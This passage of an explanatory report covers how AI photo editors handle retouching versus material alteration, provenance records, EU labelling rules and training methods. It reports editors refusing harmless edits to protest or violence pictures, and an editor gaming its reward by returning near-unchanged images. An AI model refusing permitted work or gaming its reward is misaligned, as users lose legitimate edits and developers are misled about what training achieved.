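Wording such as "my scar" is some evidence that the user is the person shown, but checking it would require matching the user's face to the photograph, which means collecting face data even from users who only want to brighten a picture. Most edits don't justify that. A better rule is to leave lasting features alone unless the request names them, and to ask the user only when the wording suggests the picture shows someone else and the edit would change such a feature.

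Vague requests are more common than malicious ones. *Editor's Choice* (2026) uses the term "editing degrees of freedom" for the range of valid ways to read an instruction. "Make the coat red" has few, but a typical vague request like "make her look better" could mean improving the lighting or changing the shape of her nose.

Developers handle such requests differently. *EditCaption* (2026) gives the instruction "optimize the image to make it look better" the lowest possible score for clarity, because no editor can carry it out. The model in *Visual Autoregressive Modeling for Instruction-Guided Image Editing* (2025) made no change when told to "look better", but removed a cloud when told to "make the sky louder". The training dataset *ScaleEdit-12M* (2026) replaces "make the person look nicer" with specific instructions, such as softening the texture of the skin. The model that writes these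 instructions is instructed to avoid distorting identity or the shape of the face.

The best default is to make only the edits that the table allows silently for the picture's most likely use. Making no edits would be safe but useless, and softening the skin, though a reasonable guess for a studio portrait, might remove the councillor's scar. For the official portrait, the default means improving the light and colour and removing the pimple. The table allows no silent edits to news pictures, so if the picture looks like news, the tool should adjust only the light and colour and mark the file. It can then list what it changed and offer to do more. If it's unclear whether a spot is a pimple or a mole, the tool should leave it.

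Another option is for the tool to ask the user first. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) instructs a model to ask another question if anything that could matter to the user is still unclear. That may work for creating a picture from nothing, when the user has to supply everything. But when someone edits a photograph, the original already shows most of what the tool needs to know, so a tool that followed this instruction literally would interrupt people far too often.

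Whatever the default is, the tool has to enforce it on the result, because prompt instructions don't reliably prevent unwanted changes. Ilyosbekov (2026), in *Localize, Don't Beautify*, asked five commercial editing services to change only the jaw and neck, or only the nose, of computer-generated faces. The most common failure was general beautification, with smoother skin, whiter teeth and slightly larger eyes, even though every request included instructions to avoid such changes.

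Ilyosbekov then aligned each result with the original and combined the two, pixel by pixel, as x(1 − w) + ew, where x is the original, e is the edited picture, and w is 1 inside the requested area, 0 outside it and between 0 and 1 along the edge. The median colour change in the part of the face that should not have changed fell from 3.14 units to 0.04. In the requested area it fell only from 6.6 to 6.1, so most of the wanted edit survived.

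The test used only 15 faces. The method can't confine an edit that is meant to affect the whole picture, and it does nothing about unwanted changes inside the requested area. But it needs no access to the model, so any company that builds a product on someone else's editor could use it.

### Fixed lists or judgement

Everything so far requires the tool to judge pictures, and a company might prefer a simple list of permitted and forbidden edits. Ohio State University's list lets staff extend a background, smooth wrinkles, tidy flyaway hair and add or remove a prop. It forbids making people unrecognisable, changing their race or ethnicity, or moving them from an office to a beach.

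Staff can read a list like this in a minute, two people will usually apply it the same way, and someone who broke it can't claim to have misunderstood a principle. It works because the university knows the pictures are for its own publicity. But in the protest photograph, the placard is a prop, so permission to swap props would let an editor change what the protest was about. The guide also tells staff to make any manipulation feel real, which is good advice for a brochure but the opposite of what a newspaper needs.

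Judging by principle handles the placard correctly because the test is what a viewer would come to believe. But it can lead to different decisions on similar requests. The main chatbots are already inconsistent in this way about scars and headscarves, and users can exploit this by rephrasing until an edit goes through. Outsiders also can't easily check whether a principle is being followed, since almost any single decision can be defended under it.

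OpenAI faced the same choice when it wrote general guidance for its models. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that different parts of a model's behaviour need different kinds of guidance, and that a useful document has to do more than list rules. In photo editing, fixed rules suit the cells where the answer hardly ever depends on the details, such as any edit to a passport photo or a change to the exposure of a holiday snapshot. Judgement suits the middle of the table despite being less consistent, because the same scar may be a blemish to its owner and a way for other people to recognise her.

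The judgement should still come with worked cases like the councillor's nine requests. If two people apply the principle to the same case and disagree, the rule-writer can decide the case and add the answer to the list. Each new entry then comes from a real dispute, and later readers can see why it is there.

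## Recording edits in the file and telling viewers

If a photograph's file records earlier edits, an editing tool, a newspaper or an online platform can learn about them without having the original.

The main open standard for such records is C2PA, named after the industry group that develops it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. "Provenance" here means a picture's history, and the coalition publicly calls a record a Content Credential. The coalition had more than 500 members in summer 2026, according to C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026).

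### How a C2PA record is built

Suppose the council's web team uses a generative editor to remove the scar from the councillor's official portrait. Under the format described in C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026), a guide for developers, the editor would record the change roughly like this:

1. It opens the portrait and lists "opened" as the first action. For a new photograph or a newly generated picture, the first action is "created".
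2. It names the portrait it opened as the parent of the new version. If the parent has its own record, the editor includes that too, so the records can form a chain back to the camera.
3. It adds an entry for each change, with the time, the name of the software and, if AI made the change, a code for that. It can also store the location of the change, for instance as a rectangle around the chin.
4. It calculates a hash of the new file, a short string of characters that comes out different if even one pixel changes.
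5. It signs the list and the hash with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

The signed package is called a manifest. It usually sits inside the image file, though software can also store it separately.

The location is optional because some editors don't work on a defined area. An editor that regenerates the whole picture has technically changed everything, so the only accurate rectangle is the entire frame, and a viewer can't use that to find the change to the chin.

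### What a signature proves

A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the file or the record since signing, and it identifies the software or device that signed them. It doesn't show that the picture is truthful, as C2PA acknowledges in its explainer. A camera that signs its photographs will also sign a photograph of a staged scene or of a doctored print.

The history can also have gaps. If someone crops a picture in a program that ignores the standard and then opens the picture in one that supports it, the crop won't appear in the list, although C2PA considers the new signer to be implicitly vouching for the crop. The removal of a bystander in the first program would also be missing.

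The record doesn't usually contain the earlier picture, which is the bigger limitation for anyone judging whether an edit was material. The software checks the parent file's record when it opens the file and stores the result, but later viewers can't repeat the check without the parent file. A resident who inspected the councillor's portrait could learn that AI had changed her chin but not see how it looked before.

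Signing can also fail technically. In September 2025, Nikon revoked the signing certificates for its Z6III camera after a photographer got the camera to sign a picture it hadn't taken. Security researchers have since analysed the C2PA protocols and concluded that the current specifications don't achieve their claimed security goals. A valid signature is still good evidence of a file's history, but a capable forger may be able to get one for a fake.

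### The terms for an edit

C2PA describes each change with an action. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry, maintains a second vocabulary, called digital source types, for describing how someone made or changed a picture. The table gives the terms that matter most for photographs of people.

| Term | Vocabulary | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
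| Colour adjustment | Action | Changes to tone, saturation and similar properties |
| Edited | Action | General changes that affect the "editorial" meaning |
| Enhanced | Action | Non-editorial improvements, such as noise reduction or sharpening |
| Placed | Action | Another picture or element added |
| Human edits | Source type | Changes made by a person without generative AI |
| Algorithmically enhanced | Source type | Automatic correction or enhancement by software |
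| Composite with trained algorithmic media | Source type | Correction, enhancement or additions by a generative model |
| Composite synthetic | Source type | Several elements combined, at least one of them AI-generated |
| Trained algorithmic media | Source type | Made entirely by a generative model |

The source types classify an edit by how it was made, so removing a speck of dust and adding tears to a protester's face both fall under "composite with trained algorithmic media" if a generative model was used.

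The actions come closer to distinguishing retouching from material alteration. The table's wording for "edited" follows *s2pa 0.1.0*, an independent software library that reproduces C2PA's definitions. Its counterpart, "enhanced", covers changes that don't affect the editorial meaning. But "editorial" is no easier to apply than "material", and whoever writes the software chooses between the two actions.

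### Somebody has to choose the term

The web team might have removed the councillor's scar with a button called "improve skin". The button's developer would have had to decide in advance which action it would record. "Enhanced" is a natural choice for a button that mostly removes pimples, but the same button may also remove scars and moles. The portrait would then carry a properly signed record that classed the scar's removal as non-editorial, although nobody had considered whether residents use the scar to recognise her.

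Existing records show that software can use the terms loosely. In *C2PA Investigations*, Bray (2025) sharpened a photograph in Adobe's Lightroom, among other edits. Lightroom's record listed the sharpening as a colour adjustment, with Adobe's own name for the setting beside it. That hardly matters for an ordinary sharpening filter, but the same entry would have been seriously misleading if a generative model had sharpened a placard and invented its wording.

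C2PA's own guide is inconsistent about how to label AI edits. In one example, an AI tool enhances an existing picture, and C2PA gives the edit the source type for material made entirely by a model. In another, an AI tool removes a tree from the background, and the edit gets the composite type. One could defend the first choice on the grounds that the source type applies only to that edit and not to the whole picture. But a platform that searches files for the "made entirely by a model" type could label a lightly enhanced photograph as fully generated.

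The specification also includes a sample record for a video in which somebody changed a man's eyes, with the description "made sure he looks like he was sleeping during the entire meeting". This is plainly a material alteration, but the format stores it the same way as another sample entry, which marks the position of an animated logo. Only the free-text description shows the difference, and software isn't required to include one.

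This is deliberate. Under its guiding principles, quoted in C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the standard should not judge whether the data in a record is good or bad. When the software picks "edited" or "enhanced", it records the developer's judgement about whether the change is material. The signature protects that judgement from tampering but doesn't check whether it is correct.

More detail would help viewers, but it can expose the person in the picture. In the tree example, the description includes what the AI removed. An equally specific entry for the portrait would reveal to every resident that the councillor has a scar on her chin, even if she had asked for its removal. An entry such as "skin retouched on chin" would be a reasonable compromise for a portrait, but too vague for a news picture.

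C2PA also suggests that its records could help advertisers obey laws on retouched bodies, such as Norway's. That would work only if the software added its own, more specific description of each edit, because a general term like "edited" doesn't distinguish slimming a waist from tidying the background.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires

Companies that supply AI editing tools in the EU must mark many of the tools' outputs. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. Independent experts chaired its drafting, and the final version dates from June 2026.

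Companies that sign the Code agree to put at least two marks in an image. The first is signed metadata stating whether AI generated or manipulated the picture. The second is an invisible watermark, a pattern in the pixels that software can detect. The Code requires both because no single technique is yet reliable, robust, effective and compatible with other companies' systems. Metadata can hold a detailed history but is easy to lose, while a watermark is harder to remove but holds very little. The Code doesn't name C2PA, but IPTC considers it the only technology that meets the requirement for signed metadata.

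The Code of Practice encourages, but doesn't require, companies to also record the type of operation, such as object removal, in the metadata. It also recommends combining several operations into a single marker, which keeps files simple but loses some of the edit history.

Each company must offer a way to detect its marks, normally free of charge. According to IPTC, fact-checkers now have to upload a picture to each company's detector in turn. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together, for example through a public sign in the picture that software can use to choose the right detector.

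The second half of the Code covers the labels that organisations must put on deep fakes. It includes three free icons, all based on the letters "AI". One adds the word "GENERATED", another adds "MODIFIED", and the third is a basic version that users can add information to. A photograph taken by a person and then turned into a deep fake with AI gets the "MODIFIED" icon, which can be placed in the top right corner, for example. Organisations may use their own equivalent label instead.

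The icon shows viewers what role AI played, not whether they can trust the picture. But a label is compulsory only for deep fakes, so the requirement depends on an effect test. A reader who sees "AI MODIFIED" can't tell whether the model changed a face or the sky behind it. The Code of Practice encourages organisations to add a second layer that explains what changed, such as a note that AI altered a face. On a website, this explanation could open with a click, but on a printed banner it would need to appear beside the icon.

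### How marks disappear

Ordinary sharing removes most metadata. A screenshot is a new file that contains none of the old record. Social networks and messaging apps often compress uploads and discard the metadata. IPTC notes that the networks that deliver pictures for websites can strip it too. Even a site that keeps the record can invalidate it by resizing the picture, because the resized picture no longer matches the recorded hash.

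In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with a C2PA record to eight platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any indication that it wasn't real. This was one test of a generated video, but edited photographs depend on the same metadata.

C2PA's remedy is to keep a copy of the record online and use a watermark or a fingerprint of the picture to find it. This works only if somebody stored the copy and the viewer's software looks in the right place. Under the Code of Practice, companies must also make their marking systems withstand compression, cropping, screenshots, and printing and scanning, as far as technically feasible. Generative editing is harder to withstand, because regenerating the whole picture may damage or remove an earlier watermark.

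### Who signs photographs now

Leica sold the first camera with built-in C2PA signing in 2023. Sony, Nikon and Canon later added it to some of their professional models. In 2025, Google's Pixel 10 phones began attaching a record to every JPEG from their own camera app, and Samsung's Galaxy S25 began adding records to pictures that users change with its AI tools.

Signing every photograph is the better approach for detecting edits. If a phone signs only its AI edits, an altered photograph stripped of its metadata is indistinguishable from an ordinary one. A missing record is grounds for suspicion when every photograph starts with one, but it doesn't prove an edit, because innocent sharing also removes records.

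There is less evidence about news sites. In October 2026, IPTC announced Metawatch, a monthly check on which publishers keep the metadata in their photographs. Its results for IPTC's own website show how fragile the system is. Four of the five sampled images carried a C2PA record signed by IPTC, and the checker classed all four records as "other_invalid", a category that doesn't give the cause. Five images from a standards body can't show how newspapers in general perform, but a local paper is unlikely to do better than the organisation that maintains the vocabulary.

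### A watermark that stores the meaning of the original

Most watermarks contain an identifier. They can show which company's tool produced a picture, but not what the picture used to show. Kim, Baek and Park (2026), in *Semantic Watermarking for Malicious Image Manipulation Detection*, propose storing a compressed description of the original picture instead, so that software can detect a change of meaning without having the original. Their method has four steps:

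1. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, converts the original into a list of 512 numbers. Pictures with similar content get lists that point in similar directions.
2. A second network compresses the list to 100 numbers. The software keeps only whether each is positive or not, which gives 100 bits.
3. An existing watermarking method hides those bits in the pixels.
4. After an edit, the software reads the bits, reconstructs an approximation of the original list and compares it with the list for the edited picture.

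Editing flips some of the bits, so Kim and colleagues trained the network on codes with random errors. They then measured how closely the reconstructed list matched the original, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The score was 0.82 with 10 of the 100 bits wrong and 0.72 with 30 wrong, slightly better than the best competing method's 0.81 and 0.70. With no errors the average was still only about 0.83, so the stored description is rough even before any editing.

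Another network sorted pictures into normal, violent and sexual with 98 per cent accuracy, but that figure does not measure how often the system detects an edit.

The evidence that this method can catch an edit comes from one picture, to which an AI editor had added violent content. On the researchers' scale, the watermarked picture was 1.98 units from the original before the edit and 4.65 units after it, with a clear shift towards the violent category. The network still classed the edited picture as normal. Kim and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the shift could give an early warning that an ordinary classifier would not. A single example can't show how often harmless edits would cause the same warning.

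The idea suits this problem better than an identifier because the watermark would carry evidence about the image's content. In its present form, it would be of little use for portraits, because a missing scar or an added smile matters to people who know the person but probably changes a 100-bit description of the whole scene very little. Kim and colleagues tested only violent and sexual content, and they expect newer editors to damage more of the bits.

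### Meta's "Made with AI" label

In spring 2024, Meta began putting a "Made with AI" label on Facebook and Instagram posts when users disclosed AI content or the company found industry markers in a file. Photographers soon complained that the label was appearing on real photographs. One was Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, who suspected that Adobe's cropping tool had triggered the label on his picture of a 1984 basketball game.

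PetaPixel found that removing a tiny speck with Photoshop's Generative Fill triggered the "Made with AI" label, while removing the same speck with older tools did not. The metadata was accurate, since a generative model had supplied a few pixels. The mistake was describing such a small edit with words that most people would take to mean that a model had made the whole picture.

Meta acknowledged that the label didn't match what people expected, and changed it to "AI info" on 1 July 2024. The new wording was vaguer but appeared on the same pictures. That September, Meta moved the label into the post's menu if AI had only edited the content, and kept it visible on fully generated content. These are the last well-documented changes, and Meta may have adjusted the system since.

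Meta's September 2024 change solved the photographers' problem by moving the label into a menu on every AI-edited photograph, including those where the label matters. Like the rule it replaced, the new rule depended on how an image was made. The White House's picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong with added tears was an edited photograph, so under this rule a correct marker in the file would have put the notice in the menu. A harmless cartoon made entirely by AI would have kept its visible label.

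A better system would use the action and the location as well as the source type. An entry for dust removal in a corner of the sky could stay in the menu, while an entry for a changed face could trigger a notice on the picture. Editing companies would have to record those details consistently for this to work, and Bray's example suggests that they don't yet.

### How viewers read labels on edited photographs

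Most experiments on AI labels, including the two by Wittenberg and colleagues, have used generated pictures. Evidence about edited photographs is much thinner.

The most directly relevant tests are those behind the EU icons, in which researchers showed different designs to people in several EU countries. According to the Code of Practice, people noticed all of the designs, but versions with a clear word such as "modified" did significantly better on noticeability and clarity. Participants also said the explicit wording made the type of content less ambiguous. The Code gives no sample size or figures. These results support putting a word beside the letters, but they don't show whether viewers form the right belief about a particular photograph.

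*Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023) reports an earlier experiment on edit histories themselves, in which Feng and colleagues showed social media posts to 595 people in the United States and Britain. A picture's edit history often made participants doubt deceptive media, especially when it revealed that someone had combined several images. That is encouraging for cases like the Stanford banner, where the history would have shown that a person in the picture had been added from elsewhere.

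The same experiment also included records that appeared incomplete or invalid, and these sometimes led people to disbelieve accurate pictures. This is a serious problem because resizing alone can invalidate a record. If a newspaper's website resizes an accurate photograph and breaks the signature on its correct history, readers could trust the photograph less than if it had no record. Until sites can keep records intact, viewers are probably better off seeing no notice than a warning that a record is invalid, unless there is separate evidence of tampering.

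It is also unclear whether some people take "modified" on a harmless edit as a sign that the picture is misleading, as they tend to do with "manipulated". The EU rule limits this risk by requiring the icon only on deep fakes. A platform that put the same word on every portrait with a retouched background could make honest photographers look like forgers, much as Meta did in 2024. A specific notice such as "AI changed the background" should reduce the confusion, but somebody would need to test it against "modified" on both harmless and misleading edits.

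## Training an editor to follow the rule

An AI editor has to learn two skills to follow a rule about retouching. The first is to change only what the user asked for. An editor with this skill would not have altered Mischa Anouk Smith's face when her partner asked for a dalmatian. The second is to recognise when the requested change is itself a material alteration, as when the council's web team asks it to remove the scar from the councillor's portrait. A model that removes the scar and leaves every other pixel alone has learned only the first skill.

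### Putting the original pixels back

Software can prevent many unrequested changes without any training, by combining the edited picture with the original as Ilyosbekov did for jaws and noses. This step is called compositing:

output = mask × edited + (1 − mask) × original

Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 120 in the original and 180 in the edited picture. The output is 180 inside the mask, where the mask value is 1, and 120 outside it, where the value is 0. At a point on the soft edge where the value is 0.25, the output is 0.25 × 180 + 0.75 × 120 = 135.

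The method also works over a long session. If each edit starts from the last composited picture, a pixel that has never been inside a mask keeps its original value no matter how many edits are made.

The weak point is the mask. In Smith's picture, a mask that was too small would have left out the dog's shadow, and one that was too large would have included part of her face. Even with a good mask, the model has to preserve the right details inside it, such as those around the eyes when someone asks the tool to remove a pair of glasses.

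### Penalties for unwanted changes

During training, a model produces a picture, and a formula called a loss measures how bad it is. The training process then adjusts the model to make the loss smaller. A loss that discourages unrequested changes could look like this:

loss = E + a(1 − s) + bD

E is the edit error, or how far the output is from the correct result inside the mask. D is the average change outside the mask. The identity similarity, s, comes from a face-recognition model, which turns each face into a list of numbers called an embedding. The similarity is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The developer chooses the weights a and b.

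The table uses invented figures for a request to make a coat red.

| Output | E | s | D | Loss without penalties | Loss with a = 0.5, b = 1 | Loss with a = 2.5, b = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent coat, altered face | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.08 | **0.10** | 0.33 | 1.25 |
| Good coat, same face | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.14 | **0.175** | 0.315 |
| Original returned unchanged | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 | **0.30** |

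Without penalties, the edit that alters the face scores highest because its coat is slightly better. Moderate penalties favour the picture the user wanted. If the penalties are five times as large, the editor scores best by leaving the photo unchanged.

The *FireRed-Image-Edit-1.0 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, describes a real version of the identity penalty. The penalty is 1 minus the identity similarity, averaged over all the faces in a picture. Its weight is proportional to the square of the noise level remaining in the picture, so it is 16 times as large at a level of 0.8 as at 0.2, but it is zero from 0.9 upwards. The developers reason that the model settles who the person is while the picture is still quite noisy, and that a strong penalty later would mostly interfere with fine detail.

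FireRed compares the face in the output with the face in the training example's correct answer, not the one in the original photograph. Other AI editors made some of those answers, so if one of them narrowed a jaw or smoothed a cheek, the penalty would teach the new model to do the same. The developers use a detector to filter AI-generated images out of the pictures they collect, partly because such images tend to have smooth textures and reduced detail. But half of the examples in the stage that teaches the model to follow instructions are synthetic.

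Another filter may work against restraint. FireRed's developers discard pairs in which the before and after pictures are nearly the same, since these seem to teach nothing. Such pairs include those in which only a pimple was removed and those in which the right answer was to change nothing.

### What a face-recognition score overlooks

Developers train face-recognition models to give the same person nearly the same embedding despite changes in lighting, make-up and age. *Semantically Aligned Gradient-Driven Context-Preserving Image Editing* (2026) relies on this consistency when adding masks and sunglasses to faces for security applications. It uses ArcFace, a widely used recognition model, to preserve facial structure and proportions while the edit covers part of the face.

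An identity score that stays high when sunglasses cover someone's eyes will probably stay high when a scar is removed from their chin, and it may barely change if their skin is slightly lightened. This is an inference from the score's purpose, and a direct test on scars and skin tones would be stronger evidence. Even so, a high score is poor evidence that a portrait is intact.

The penalty for changes outside the mask barely rises when the editor alters a scar. Suppose the scar covers 150 pixels of a one-megapixel picture and each of them changes by a fifth of the brightness scale. The average squared change is then 0.04 × 150/1,000,000, or 0.000006. A faint colour shift across the sky would add more to the penalty. Averaging over the face alone, at perhaps 40,000 pixels, makes the figure 25 times larger but still tiny. To preserve scars, a developer would have to locate them first and penalise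 changes to them separately.

*InstaFace* (2025) gives the editor more information by combining features from a face-recognition model with features from a general model of pictures and language. The second set is meant to preserve things like hair and accessories. The paper lists excessive smoothing among the common faults of earlier methods.

Adding a written description of the person to the edit request can also help. Seo and colleagues did this to reduce changes in apparent race. They used a model to write the descriptions, which covered skin tone and "distinctive features" and so could mention a scar. The method needs no retraining, but it depends on the describing model detecting the scar.

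### Drift over a long session

Compositing can't stop drift inside the mask when a user edits the same area repeatedly. *Why Do DiT Editors Drift?* (2026) lists oversmoothing, colour shifts and changes to identity among the results.

One remedy is to train the editor for long sessions, as Zhao and colleagues did in their work on repeated edits. They show that without the part of the training they call the identity branch, an editor can keep following instructions while changing the person's appearance. In the one example they chose to illustrate this, a chef's appearance starts to change at the first edit and has shifted substantially by the tenth.

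*ACEdit* (2026) tests another form of extra training on the editor FLUX.2 Klein. After each real instruction, the researchers told the model four times to "keep the image as is". The original model accumulated colour shifts and lost detail, while the retrained one was more stable. When the researchers changed a background three times, a rival method that needs no training kept the colour of an earlier sunset, which turned a bear reddish and a clock face pink. A portrait editor that retained colours this way could keep skin tone steady in one session, but in another it could carry an orange cast into the next background.

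Training data can also contain drift. Developers often create examples of long sessions by running an existing editor several times in a row. The three commercial models whose quality fell in *MTEdit* (GPT Image 2, Nano Banana 2 and Seedream 5.0 Lite) were producing examples of this kind, and a new model trained on them would learn from degraded images. Google DeepMind says Nano Banana 2 excels at keeping characters consistent but acknowledges that it "may not always get it right".

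### Labelling examples from a written rule

None of this teaches an editor whether to remove the scar at all. The most direct way to teach that is to write the rule down, collect edits, and label each with the response the rule requires.

A language model that can read pictures could do much of the labelling. *SafeEditor* (2025) uses a template with slots for the content policies, the request and the picture. The model reasons about whether the picture breaks any policy, then accepts or rejects it. For retouching, the policy slot could hold the table that pairs the kind of change with the use of the picture, and the model could choose one of the five responses instead of accepting or rejecting. Changing the rule would mean editing the text in the slot and labelling again.

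*Trust Your Critic* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that models which struggle to judge an edit are good at describing how two pictures differ. Its method, FIRM, therefore has one model list the differences between the original and the result, both obvious and small. A second model reads the list, the pictures and the request, then scores the edit on execution (doing what was asked) and consistency (leaving the rest alone). The researchers used FIRM to build a training set of 370,000 scored edits.

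That order suits a retouching rule well, because two people can check whether the scar on her chin is gone, and whether the change matters is a separate judgement. The list would need to be thorough, because the second model can't weigh a change that the first one missed.

### Learning from preferences

Rules don't cover everything, so developers also train on people's choices. Someone sees two edits of the same photograph and picks the better one. From many such choices, a second model, called a reward model, learns to give each edit a score. In the simplest version, the predicted chance that a person prefers A to B is

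P = 1/(1 + e^−(score A − score B))

and the training loss is −log P whenever the person did choose A. If the scores are 2 and 1, P is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the model has them the wrong way round, P is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31, so training pushes the scores apart in the right direction. The developer then trains the editor to produce pictures that score well.

In *EditReward*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built a reward model of this kind for edits. They had six editors produce candidate results for 9,557 pairs of pictures and instructions. For each pair, trained raters scored seven candidates from 1 to 4, once for following the instruction and once for visual quality. These scores gave more than 200,000 preference pairs. The model also predicts how uncertain each score is, so that doubtful cases count for less.

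The instructions to raters deal well with unrequested changes. Raters mark down changes nobody asked for as well as pictures that come back unchanged, and they give the top score to an edit that is "surgical and flawless". But the instructions include no criterion for whether the requested change is material. An editor that perfectly painted the man out of the councillor's picture would get full marks on both scales. The top score for visual quality even requires the edit to be undetectable, which is what makes a fabrication convincing.

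Two technical choices would also make the method less effective for faces. Wu and colleagues shrank their training pictures to 448 pixels, so a scar eight pixels wide in a 4,000-pixel photograph would be less than one pixel wide. They also entered a pair of edits twice, with opposite winners, when the two tied overall because one followed the instruction better and the other looked better. This is a sensible way to teach a trade-off, but if one picture kept the scar and the other looked better without it, the reward model would learn to rate them about equally.

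Developers can skip the reward model and train the editor directly on the pairs. When FireRed's developers did this, the model sometimes got worse at producing the preferred pictures as it moved away from the rejected ones. They fixed this by giving the preferred pictures more weight. A portrait editor therefore needs plenty of good examples with the moles still there, in addition to penalties for bad retouching.

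### The editor that changes nothing

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues first gave their editor a reward that weighted consistency and execution equally. Training went wrong because returning a near-copy of the input was much easier than making a good edit.

The arithmetic makes this unsurprising. With both scores on a scale from 0 to 1, an unchanged picture gets 1 for consistency and 0 for execution, so its reward is 0.5. A clumsy but honest attempt might get 0.4 and 0.5, for a reward of 0.45. Raising the weight on execution to 0.6 helped only slightly. What worked was multiplying the two:

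reward = execution × (0.6 + 0.4 × consistency)

An unchanged picture now earns nothing, while the clumsy attempt earns 0.5 × 0.76, or 0.38.

This formula is too forgiving of unrequested changes to photographs of people. An edit that does everything asked but ruins the rest of the picture still scores 0.6, the same as one that preserves everything else and completes 60 per cent of the request. It would be better to train a portrait tool with no reward for an edit that changes a lasting feature without being asked.

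The formula also gives no reward for refusing or asking. If the editor responds to "remove the scar" with a question, its execution score is zero and so is its reward, even when a question is the right response. An editor trained this way learns to comply, so either another model has to decide first whether to edit, refuse or ask, or the training has to reward good questions separately.

An automatic judge may fail to detect that an editor left the image unchanged. Seo and colleagues had people and AI models score the same 500 edits for how well they carried out the request. For Step1X-Edit, the editor that most often ignored requests, the AI models' scores averaged 3.9 out of 5, while the people's averaged 3.0.

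### How raters' taste gets into the editor

Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, asked 47 people to rank faces. The participants believed all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. When comparing two real photographs, participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, even when told to judge image quality. The effect was larger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference.

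The researchers then changed 40 facial attributes one at a time in 100 portraits and scored the results with five reward models trained on human preferences. For four of the five, attractiveness correlated most strongly with the score, at 0.49 to 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match. Three of those four also gave lower scores to faces edited to look chubbier. The exception was ImageReward, whose raters' instructions put less emphasis on personal taste.

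Training against such a score can override the user's request. When Mannering and colleagues asked one image generator for "a photo of an unattractive face", another model rated the results at 0.15 for attractiveness on a scale from 0 to 1. After 20 steps of adjusting the pictures to raise their score from a reward model, the average attractiveness rating was 0.87.

These scorers judge newly generated pictures without an original to compare them with. A reward model for edits sees the original and can penalise a changed face, so its bias may be weaker. But the raters for *EditReward* also scored "aesthetic quality", and their instructions did not rule out a higher score for a slimmer jaw. This is a plausible source of the beautified faces that Smith and Ilyosbekov got, though nobody has traced those cases to it.

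The pull may extend to race and gender. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) reports that optimising pictures for reward models shifted demographic traits that the request hadn't mentioned, and that race and gender predicted the scores. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) attributes such patterns to image fidelity, so the cause is in some dispute. Fidelity doesn't easily explain the attractiveness result with real photographs, but that result doesn't settle the question for race.

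Mannering and colleagues reduced the bias by adding a correction to each score based on how attractive the face was. For one reward model and one generator, the correlation fell from 0.33 to 0.09. Because an edit reward model has the original photo, it could improve on this by correcting only for the change in attractiveness, so people's actual looks wouldn't affect the correction. If the user asked only for a red coat, an edit that also made the face prettier would lose points.

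### A separate model that reads the request

A separate language model can read the request and look at the picture first, then choose whether to edit silently, mark, label, ask or refuse. The company can update this model without retraining the editor, and the model can write down its reason for each decision.

OpenAI already uses models in this position, but for its content policies. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports that the version that reasons before drawing has learned to turn a forbidden request into a permitted one. Before the final filters, it made forbidden pictures in response to 6.7 per cent of prompts designed to produce them, compared with 22 per cent for the faster version. The same training could suit retouching, because the best answer to "make her look better" for a news picture is often a smaller edit, such as better exposure, rather than a refusal.

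OpenAI's card for Images 2.5 describes a monitor trained to reason about the intent of a request as well as the policies. It reports how often unsafe pictures get through, but not how often the system refuses a harmless edit. (OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now also lists a card for Images 2.6.) Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* reports a test for "unjustified refusals" on the model beneath Nano Banana 2, but the test covers borderline prompts in general, not portraits specifically.

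Editors sometimes refuse harmless requests. In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) paired 660 pictures with nine standard requests and sent them to several editors, including a Gemini and a GPT image model from 2025. When the pictures were harmless but came from risky categories such as violence or politics, which includes protests, Gemini refused about 11 per cent of harmless requests, such as adjusting the brightness or blurring private details, and GPT refused about 7 per cent. On 200 everyday photographs, the rates were 3.6 and 0.7 per cent. The councillor might therefore have more trouble brightening her protest picture than a holiday snapshot.

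When a picture really was unsafe, both systems refused about a fifth of requests to blur or obscure the harmful part. Safeguards against harmful edits can also block someone trying to protect a person in a photograph.

The systems' refusals depended far more on the wording of the request than on the picture. For harmful requests, they refused about equally often whether the picture was safe or unsafe. GPT refused every example of one harmful request but allowed a third of the examples of another, although an automatic checker rated the two texts as equally risky. Yang and colleagues suspect that GPT was reacting to keywords. Newer models may do better, but relying on wording would be a serious problem for a retouching rule, because "clean up her skin" is the same request whether the picture shows a pimple or a burn scar.

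### The missing dataset

None of the published methods described here trains an editor directly on the threshold between retouching and material alteration. They train editors to preserve faces, please raters or obey content policies. A large company could have unpublished work that does train on the threshold, but the system cards don't describe any such work.

A suitable dataset could start with 2,000 photographs of people who have agreed to the use of altered versions. Nine requests for each, like those for the councillor's picture, and three possible uses would give 54,000 cases. That is within reach, considering that the raters for *EditReward* scored about 67,000 pictures. Each record would need:

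- the original and the edited picture at full resolution;
- a list of every difference, with a note of whether anyone requested it;
- the kind of feature that changed, and the intended use of the picture;
- the response that the rule requires, from at least three raters who can see both pictures.

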